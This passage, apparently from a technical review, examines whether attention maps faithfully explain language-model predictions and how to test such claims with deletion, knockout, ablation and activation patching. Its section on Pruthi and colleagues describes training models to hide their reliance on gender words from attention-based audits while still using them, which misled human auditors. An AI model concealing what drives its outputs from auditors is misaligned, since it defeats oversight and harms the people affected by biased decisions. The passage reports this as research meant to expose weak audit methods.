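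Developers still cite this defence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and uses the model's attention over sentences to explain its predictions. Besides citing the defence, the paper checks how the predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are removed.

### Models that hide what they use

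Someone who audits a hiring system might look at the attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." to see whether the system uses gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could cheat in such an audit. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\alpha_i\Big)$$

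The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and 0.69λ if they get half of it, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 1. The penalty doesn't stop the model from using those words in other ways.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers had removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and reached 96.4% accuracy. Without those words in the text, accuracy was 93.3%. With the penalty on attention to gender words, their share of attention fell below 0.01%, but accuracy was 96.7%, which the model could hardly have reached without using gender.

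The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once and does not generate any. BERT classifies a text using the final vector of a special token. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade attention from this token to the review. The share of attention on the review fell from 96.2% to under 0.001%, even in the head where it was highest. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although BERT could only guess when given the Wikipedia sentence alone.

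In the simpler models, the researchers found out how a model can use the forbidden words while giving them almost no attention. The BiLSTM moves the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. On a task where the model had to infer a person's gender from pronouns, the researchers set the attention on all pronouns to exactly zero after training, and the BiLSTM still got more than 99% of cases right. A model with no encoder cannot move information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% under the same treatment. It had learned much longer vectors for the forbidden words, so that even a tiny weight on them affected the sum.

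The penalty lowered accuracy in some cases. On the film reviews with an added sentence, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. The experiments also prove only that a model *can* use words with almost no attention on them, since ordinary language models aren't trained to hide which words they use. But the mechanisms that made this possible also occur without the penalty. Any model with context-dependent vectors mixes information between positions, and vectors differ in length.

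### High weight on the wrong side

A high weight can also mislead. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review negative, and the review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Both phrases may matter to the prediction, but "good service" is evidence against it. Attention weights are never below zero, so a heat map shades both phrases in the same colour, and a reader will probably take all the shaded words as reasons for the prediction.

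Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, their test takes the item with the highest weight, removes it, and compares the model's confidence in its original prediction before and after:

$$\Delta C=\text{confidence with the item}-\text{confidence without it}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, removing the item made the model more confident in its prediction, which the test counts as a violation. The test averages over three removal methods because any single one can distort the input.

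In the simpler models, the item with the highest attention weight failed the test in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for an item chosen at random. In the transformers, the figures were 45.4% and 46.8%, so the top weight barely indicated whether an item supported or opposed the answer. The weights partly tracked the size of an item's effect in either direction, with a rank correlation of 0.36 across all items, compared with zero for random scores.

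Liu and colleagues got far fewer violations when they combined the weights with gradients, which can be positive or negative. In their transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, the best such method failed in 21.2% of cases. These models answered questions about images, and their attention often fell on regions of a picture rather than words. The task may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of model, since a simpler model that also answered questions about images had violations in about 40% of cases.

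### What people make of the maps

An unfaithful heat map could seriously mislead the people who read it. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students highlighted biographies from three BiLSTM classifiers, all of which relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's highlights, but 0% when they saw highlights from a model trained to hide its use of gender. They still rated the 0% model's highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary model's. The third model, an adversary built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, also hid the influence of gender completely, but its highlights scored only 1.00 because it tended to put all its attention on a single uninformative word. The sample was very small, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

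Highlighting words may be persuasive in itself. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random. The survey *Attention, please!* (2021) mentions tests in which attention weights closely resembled people's judgments of what deserved attention. This resemblance makes attention maps plausible, and perhaps more likely to mislead people when the maps are wrong.

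In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, a transformer that was very accurate at this task. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the attention highlights at about 1.6 to 2.6 on average, depending on the type of article and the style of highlighting, but rated the model's stated probability above 4. Shaded backgrounds did better than bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely. The highlights showed attention weights averaged over all heads in the last layer, so a different choice of heads might have been more useful.

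*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports a study in which 180 people judged explanations of an image classifier. The "attention" maps did not improve their trust in the classifier or their ability to predict its mistakes. But the maps came from other methods for finding important parts of an image, and the classifier was a convolutional network, so despite the paper's title, the results are not evidence about attention weights.

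### From classifiers to language models

Very little of this evidence comes from models that write text. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads, or self-attention as in transformers, might behave differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate mostly concerned encoder models that classify text, and studies the question in generative models by changing their attention and observing what they do.

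The argument from mixing applies at least as strongly to transformers, because a position in the upper layers may represent its own word only loosely. But it would be wrong to carry over the finding that shuffled weights hardly matter, because it came largely from tasks where the evidence was spread over the whole text, and the notice period may appear in a single clause. The diabetes summaries, where the weights did matter, are a closer parallel.

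Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that randomly shuffling the attention weights had a considerable effect on the model that answered questions about CNN articles. They also observed that in the published adversarial examples for question answering, the attention had only moved to another copy of the right word. In one example, the text puts both John and Sandra in the garden, and the question asks where Sandra is. Attending to the word "garden" in the part about John also gives the correct answer. If "garden" had appeared only once, it would have been much harder to move the attention without changing the answer.

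Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested attention maps on generative models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models texts that contradicted stored knowledge, such as one that moved the Welsh football club Newport County to Ankara, and measured how much the maps reduced uncertainty about whether a model had answered from the text or from memory. Weights from the most influential head in the last layer reduced it by only about 9%. Weights from the head that most favoured the chosen answer over its rival, selected from all layers, reduced it by about 16.5%. When the task was to tell which of two passages a model had used, the reduction was about 25%. Choosing the head by its effect helps, but most of the uncertainty remains.

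Researchers still compare attention on right and wrong answers without changing the attention to test its effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) does so for ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. A user states a false belief and then asks whether they believe it, so the correct answer is in the prompt. In all ten models, the stated claim received a larger share of attention when the answer was wrong, and in nine the difference was statistically significant, even after allowing for the length of the claim. The extra attention may have caused the errors, for instance by leading the models to judge whether the claim was true, or more confusing claims may have caused both the extra attention and the errors.

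## What does an attention map leave out?

An attention map shows a head's weights but not the value vectors they multiply. It also labels each position with the word at that position, although the vector there may hold information from other words. Someone using the map to find out why a model missed a fact can therefore blame the wrong cause.

### Weights and values

The table uses invented numbers to show what one head takes from three tokens in the contract example. The transformed value is the value vector after multiplication by $W_O$, and its first entry raises the logit of "sixty".

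| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length of contribution | Push towards "sixty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first token) | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| sixty | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| days | 0.1 | (0, 8) | (0, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0 |

A heat map would shade "The" darkest, but "sixty", with less than a third of the weight, adds a vector six times as long. The token "days" has the smallest weight and adds the longest vector, but in a direction that doesn't affect the logit of "sixty".

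*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight, and applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In a typical head, the lengths of the transformed values varied by about 22% around their mean, so the weights were a rough guide to the contributions of ordinary words. They were a bad guide for the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. It received a large share of the attention but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). This would explain an earlier observation, cited in the paper, that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

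They also tested whether lengths match words more accurately than weights do in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest weight or the longest contribution, and compared the result with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. A standard word-alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%.

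These rates are for the English word the model had just read. The rates for the word it was about to write were 47.7% and 41.4%. In one example, the model had just read "a" and was about to write "student". The earlier layers attended to "ein" and the later ones to "Schüler", so maps from an earlier and a later layer would highlight different words for the same position.

Measuring the length of each contribution corrects for small value vectors, but it doesn't show whether the contribution helps the right answer. By this measure, "days" would be the most important token in the table. Two long contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out.

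### Attention sinks

In generative models, the first token often plays the role of "The" in the table. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed this while trying to save memory in long conversations. One obvious way is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When they kept only the last 1,024 tokens as Llama 2 13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered.

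Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. They argue that heads put attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere on the first token because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token also never takes in information from other tokens, since the causal mask lets it attend only to itself.

Later work traced how the sink forms. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that an early feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B adds very large values to a few entries of the first token's vector. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which makes the first token's other entries tiny and leaves almost the same vector whatever the token was. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed such extreme values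 when placed first. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and a head whose queries lie close to this key attends to it by default. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's keys and values are unusually short. The token still gets a high attention score because its key makes a smaller angle with the queries than other keys do, but its short value adds little to the output.

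*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker.

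Barbero and colleagues argue that models need such a way of doing nothing, because repeated mixing would make the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. This test is weakened by the possibility that a model that always had a marker in training simply breaks without it. When they trained small models with the marker always present and then removed it, prediction error nearly tripled.

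Their claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts now looks too strong. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an explicit gate that adjusts each head's output depending on the current text. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 6.4%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. This suggests that models use sinks as a workaround for turning heads off, and mostly stop when they have a gate that can do it. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a model could have the same perplexity and still be worse at finding a single distant fact.

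Most models in use have sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight of more than 0.8, as did 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. If a head gives 0.8 to the first token, the sixty-day clause can get at most 0.2, so a low weight on the clause doesn't mean that the head gave more weight to some other part of the contract.

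A head with a strong sink may still be useful. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched off heads that seemed inactive on the text at hand in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could switch off just over 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on a multiple-choice exam within 1% of the original. That is far less than the 46% of heads with strong sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that many of these heads do useful work with the rest of their attention. For most models, a short output vector was a better sign of an inactive head than any pattern in the attention weights. Looking only at the weight on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

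Some sinks may carry content after all. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output. The first token of a causal model can't summarize the text after it, but sinks also form at later positions, such as full stops, line breaks and image patches, which can take in information from earlier positions.

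### Words that hold other words' information

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tool for browsing what attention heads do across many texts, reports an attention map that looks like nonsense. It comes from a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that mostly attends between names of places and people. In a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentioned Ivory Coast, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

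The researchers got a first clue from sentences they wrote themselves. At "Europe", the head attended to Zambia, the only country in the list that isn't European. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others when processing the country's name. So this head, among other things, links a place with something that doesn't belong to it.

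The vector at the position of "a" contained information about a country, even though the word itself doesn't refer to one. When the researchers broke the attention score into its parts, the largest part came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. If the mismatch between the two countries raised the score, removing the mismatch should lower it. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used Lusaka, Zambia's capital, instead, it fell to 0.10.

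The Zambia feature came from an earlier head. The only word before "a" with any connection to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Among the heads that attended from "a" to this word, the researchers found one that wrote the same Zambia features that the later head read at "a". They inferred this from the earlier head's output, and switching that head off would have tested it more directly. The mismatch also doesn't explain the full 0.87, since the median was only 0.27 when they replaced Ivory Coast with each of the other 51 African countries.

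The same thing could happen with the contract. An early head might copy the notice period to the full stop at the end of the clause, and a later head might fetch it from there. The later head's map would then show strong attention to the full stop and weak attention to "sixty", even though the model had used the clause.

### Attention rollout

An attention map of one layer cannot show such relays, so Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed combining the maps of all layers. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$. It mixes this half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's vector forward unchanged. Then it multiplies the matrices from the bottom layer up:

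$$\tilde A^{(\ell)}=\left(\tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I\right)\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here is the Zambia case with two layers and invented weights. In the first layer, "a" attends to "chikumbuso" with weight 0.6 and to itself with 0.4, while "Ivory" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "Ivory" attends to "a" with weight 0.8 and to itself with 0.2. After the mixing step, the weight from "a" to "chikumbuso" is 0.3 and the weight from "Ivory" to "a" is 0.4. Multiplying along the path gives "chikumbuso" a share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in what "Ivory" receives, compared with zero in the second layer's own map.

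Abnar and Zuidema tried rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for plain attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model, a compressed version of BERT that classified film reviews, rollout only raised the correlation with gradients from 0.09 to 0.13.

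One reason for the weak result may be that rollout still uses only attention weights. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so a sink counts at its full attention weight although it contributes little. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, also cautions that rollout describes propagation through attention and does not follow the exact changes in the model's hidden states. Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer one asks about, so for the contract it would not show which words favoured "sixty" and which favoured "thirty".

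Abnar and Zuidema, whose models had no causal mask, anticipated a further problem with generative models. A causal mask lets each layer pass influence only to the same token or to earlier ones, so the product of many layers concentrates at the start of the text. The half-and-half rule counteracts this by keeping some weight in place, but the effect is weak in a deep model. After 32 layers, the share that stays in place through the residual stream alone is $1/2^{32}$, less than one part in four billion. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and tested it on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout scored 23.1 for precision, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

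Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested whether other proportions would work better. In ten generative models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they compared rollout's estimate of each position's influence with a measurement based on gradients. They scored the mismatch as the average distance that influence would have to move to make the two match, as a share of the text's length. The score was 0.62 without the residual stream and 0.60 with the half-and-half rule, so the usual correction hardly helped. When they measured how much attention adds to the residual stream in each layer and used those proportions, the score fell to 0.09.

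This fix makes rollout usable for studying position bias, a model's tendency to use text more or less because of its position. But the profiles are averages over many texts, mostly 256 tokens long, so a good match doesn't mean that rollout can identify which words led to a particular answer.

### Heads with several jobs

An attention head can do more than the task it was found in, though researchers often name it after that task and expect it to do the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic identified a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps track the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the same head across ordinary text, they found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also joins the pieces of long words, attending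 from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they are probably not a single behaviour. The researchers still could not fully describe them. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only when the year was from 1000 to 1986, a limit their earlier analysis had not revealed.

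Another head had seemed to be specific to multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In those texts, too, it seemed to retrieve whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this head probably performs one general function, though they have checked only a few examples. They conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

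How common such heads are depends on what counts as a separate role. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten features that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, was most responsible for writing. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. That estimate may be too high, because the multiple-choice head's uses would also look unrelated to someone who hadn't noticed what they had in common.

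For the contract, this makes a low weight from a known "answer-finding" head hard to interpret. The head may have been identified using short quiz questions and do something else in legal text. Other heads may also do its usual job there. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that single jobs are spread over several heads. They trained a simplified copy of an attention layer, built from separate features. When each feature could use only one head, the copy needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They presented this as preliminary, and in May 2026 Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

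### Averages over heads and layers

Averaging the thousand or more maps for a single text can hide what one head does. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. If one of them gave the sixty-day clause a weight of 0.9 and the others gave it nothing, the clause's average weight would be 0.0009. The first token would average at least 0.37, since 46% of the heads give it more than 0.8. In the 405-billion-parameter model, the first token's average would be at least 0.63. An average map of either model therefore mostly shows the sink.

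Layers differ just as much. When Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model's attention weights to align the word just read, the error rate was 29.8% in the best layer but averaged 68.5% over all layers. It is hard to choose the right layer without a reference alignment. The layer with the largest contributions was the best for the word just read, with an error rate of 25.0% when judged by lengths. For the word about to be written, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83.0%.

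*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns how much to rely on each head's attention weights, instead of averaging the heads or guessing which ones matter. It learns this by removing parts of the context and recording how the output changes. The combined weights then predicted the effects of new removals about as well as methods that need much more computation. So the weights of individual heads do contain information about what an answer depends on, but the method needed removals to identify the informative heads.

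## How can a claim about attention be tested?

Suppose a developer finds that a model gave the sixty-day clause little attention before it answered "thirty days", and concludes that the low attention caused the error. The developer can test this by only observing the model, by changing the contract, or by changing values inside the model while it runs. These tests generally give stronger evidence in that order, but any of them can mislead.

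### Comparing failures with successes

The simplest test is to check whether the same attention pattern also occurs when the model gets the answer right. Rana (2026) did this in *Semantic Gravity Wells* for an instruction that models often break. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, without using the most natural answer. For example, it had to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". It used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

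The instruction may draw attention to the forbidden word, but that can't explain the failures. The model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures and 92.6% of the successes. The first version of the paper sorted failures into types without checking how often the same signs appeared among successes.

The successes also have to be comparable to the failures. Without the instruction, the model gave the forbidden word an average probability of 0.80 on the prompts it later failed and 0.39 on the others, so Rana compared prompts with similar starting probabilities. For the contract, a fair comparison would use contracts of similar length with the clause in a similar place. Any remaining difference in attention would be only a correlation. Finding no difference doesn't rule out attention as the cause either, since Rana averaged the weights over heads, which could hide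 a difference in a few of them.

### Estimating contributions

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. Many use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in a word's vector. Integrated gradients averages this effect over a series of steps from an empty input to the real one. Relevance propagation divides the answer's logit among the units of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the words.

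Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine gradients with attention. In each layer, the word at position $i$ gets the score

$$H_i=\max\left(0,\ \alpha_i\,(g\cdot v_i)\right),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a softened attention weight, $v_i$ is the value vector and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the attention output. In the earlier invented example, "The", "sixty" and "days" had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but with the direction of the answer taken into account, their scores would be 0.07, 0.60 and 0. The formula corrects the heat map's mistake, but it also sets every negative contribution to zero. A word that pushed against "sixty" would look as if it had no effect.

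Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the model's components rather than among words. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logit is a sum, and researchers can calculate each layer's share. For prompts where the forbidden word was very likely from the start, Rana found that the last feed-forward layer added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the last attention layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. These figures count only direct contributions, so they don't establish that the feed-forward layer matters more than attention. An earlier attention layer may have supplied the information that the feed-forward layer used.

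Gradients can also be a poor guide because they measure the effect of a tiny change, and deleting a clause is a large one. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested a gradient method on a film review containing the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The method picked "a" and "movie" as the most important words, and every random selection of words they tried did better.

### Changing the text

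Deletion tests check such rankings. Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer's probability drops when the tester removes the supposedly important words. Sufficiency measures how much of it remains when the tester keeps only those words. The two can differ. If the contract gives the notice period twice, either clause is sufficient, but removing only one of them barely lowers the answer's probability.

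Removing words also produces odd text, which can change a prediction whichever words are missing. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the chosen words with random selections of the same size. They first compute how much of the prediction the chosen words preserve:

$$\text{share preserved}=\frac{\text{score with only the chosen words}-\text{score with empty input}}{\text{score with full text}-\text{score with empty input}}$$

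In one example, the model gives a review a 0.78 probability of being positive, 0.72 when only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, and 0.50 when the input is empty. The two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, or 79%. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random selections do, their win rate is 92%.

In the same example, the win rate falls to 44% when the tester replaces the remaining words with text from other reviews instead of deleting them. Replacement also lowered some win rates on real data. The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, selecting the top 20% of words by attention or gradient. When Llama 3.2 3B judged how two sentences were logically related, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both methods gave about 77%. Replacement is not always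 the stricter test, since it gave most models higher win rates than deletion on long film reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that nearly a third of the explanations were worse than random, because 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50% with deletion. But 16 of these had win rates between 39.5% and 50%, so most are more fairly described as "little better or worse than random". Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. The attention scores were averages over all heads and layers, so the results are weak evidence about well-chosen heads.

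A fair test must also keep the same number of words for each method. In an older test called Soft-NS, each word is kept with a probability equal to its importance score, and a good explanation should preserve the prediction. Huang and Chan noticed that this favors methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a test result of 0.132, while attention kept 17 words and got 0.052. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat the random scores, keeping 62 words and getting 0.138.

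Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. This correction makes every method keep the same expected number of words. Random scores then ranked last for sufficiency in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But for comprehensiveness, last-layer attention was slightly worse than random in one model (0.768 against 0.779) and slightly better in the other (0.507 against 0.499).

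Even a well-controlled deletion test shows only that the answer depends on certain words, not how information from those words reached the answer. Huang and Chan partly address this by running the test twice, once with attention recomputed for the altered text and once with the original attention weights frozen. In the frozen run, the output changes mainly because the words' content is missing, not because the heads attend elsewhere.

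### Blocking a connection

Attention knockout tests whether information moves directly from one position to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" followed by "Apple".

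One experiment blocked the last position's attention to the subject of the question, such as "Beats Music", in several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position seems to first collect what is being asked about the subject, and later collect information about the subject itself.

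If blocking a connection changes the answer, the connection normally carries information the model uses. If the answer stays the same, the model may have got the information through another position, such as the full stop at the end of the clause. To rule this out, the developer would have to block attention to the whole clause and to later positions that might hold a copy of the information.

Knockout also has the side effect of raising the remaining weights, since they must still sum to 1. In the earlier worked example, "keep", "that" and "in" had weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Blocking "keep" raises the other two to 0.27 and 0.73, and changes the head's output from (0.42, 0.67) to (1.27, 0). The second number, the push towards "mind", falls to 0 as intended, but the first triples, which could also affect the answer.

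Results from one family of models may not hold for another. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers were mainly responsible for adding facts about the subject at its last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the output of whole layers in Qwen-based models and found that the early attention layers contributed more to recall at that token than the feed-forward layers did.

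### Switching off a head

Ablation tests whether the model needs a particular head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which may itself disrupt the model. Suppose a head always adds between 4 and 6 to some number in the residual stream. Later layers will have adapted to a value near 5, so a zero could disrupt them even if the head's variation doesn't matter for the task. Mean ablation avoids this by inserting the head's average output. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from a different prompt, which is a value the head does produce.

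Kadem and Zheng describe an early study that switched off each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng also point out that removing heads one at a time can hide the importance of two heads that do the same job, because removing either has little effect but removing both may have a large one. The same method can help find heads that fetch facts from the context, provided the test accounts for such duplicates.

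### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the contract has a sixty-day notice period and the model answers "sixty". In the corrupted run, the contract says "thirty" and the model answers "thirty". The third run also uses the thirty-day contract, but the researcher replaces one attention head's output with that head's output from the clean run.

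The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "sixty" minus the logit of "thirty". The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit differences are 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is (1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.7. The patch restores 70% of the preference for "sixty", so the head's output carries information that helps the model distinguish "sixty" from "thirty".

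Probabilities can distort such comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer logit differences, but a patch that simply damages the model may lower the logit of "thirty" and so appear to favour "sixty". It therefore helps to check the two logits separately as well.

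The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the test can find. If the researcher replaces "sixty" with "thirty", a head that identifies the notice-period clause may do the same thing in both runs. Patching it would then have no effect, even though the model couldn't answer without it. The researcher could find this head by instead swapping the notice period with the payment period elsewhere in the contract. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what each component does, and a broad range of prompts for confirming the result.

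The texts must also line up token by token if the researcher wants to patch positions inside them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a 2026 paper, leaves deletions and added distractors out of its patching tests because they change the number of tokens. This requirement is an obstacle for work on long contexts, where the obvious comparison is between a short prompt that works and a long one that fails.

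Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. Noise made a group of middle layers look two to five times as important as replacement did. In GPT-2 Small, they studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The two methods identified different heads, and one head that earlier work had found helpful seemed harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words.

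Patching can also provide evidence against an explanation based on attention. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction to avoid a word, then copied values at the last position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. In cases where the model had avoided the word, copying the residual stream after the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. Copying any one layer's attention output changed it by at most 0.10. The instruction's effect therefore doesn't depend on a single layer's attention at that position, though several layers together could still produce it.

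### Necessary or sufficient

Patching can run in two directions. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run, as in the contract example, tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and show that they can give opposite results.

| How components A and B work together | Clean A copied into corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into clean run |
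|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either one is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

For example, the model may need one head to find the right clause and another to identify what information is needed. Restoring only one of them doesn't recover the answer, so a researcher who tests only for sufficiency will miss both. Testing only for necessity would miss two heads that each copy "sixty" to the last position, because the model can still answer when either one is removed.

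A late component can also be sufficient to restore the answer even if it does only the last step, because its saved value comes from a clean run and already reflects the earlier steps. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" even if the head is not restored.

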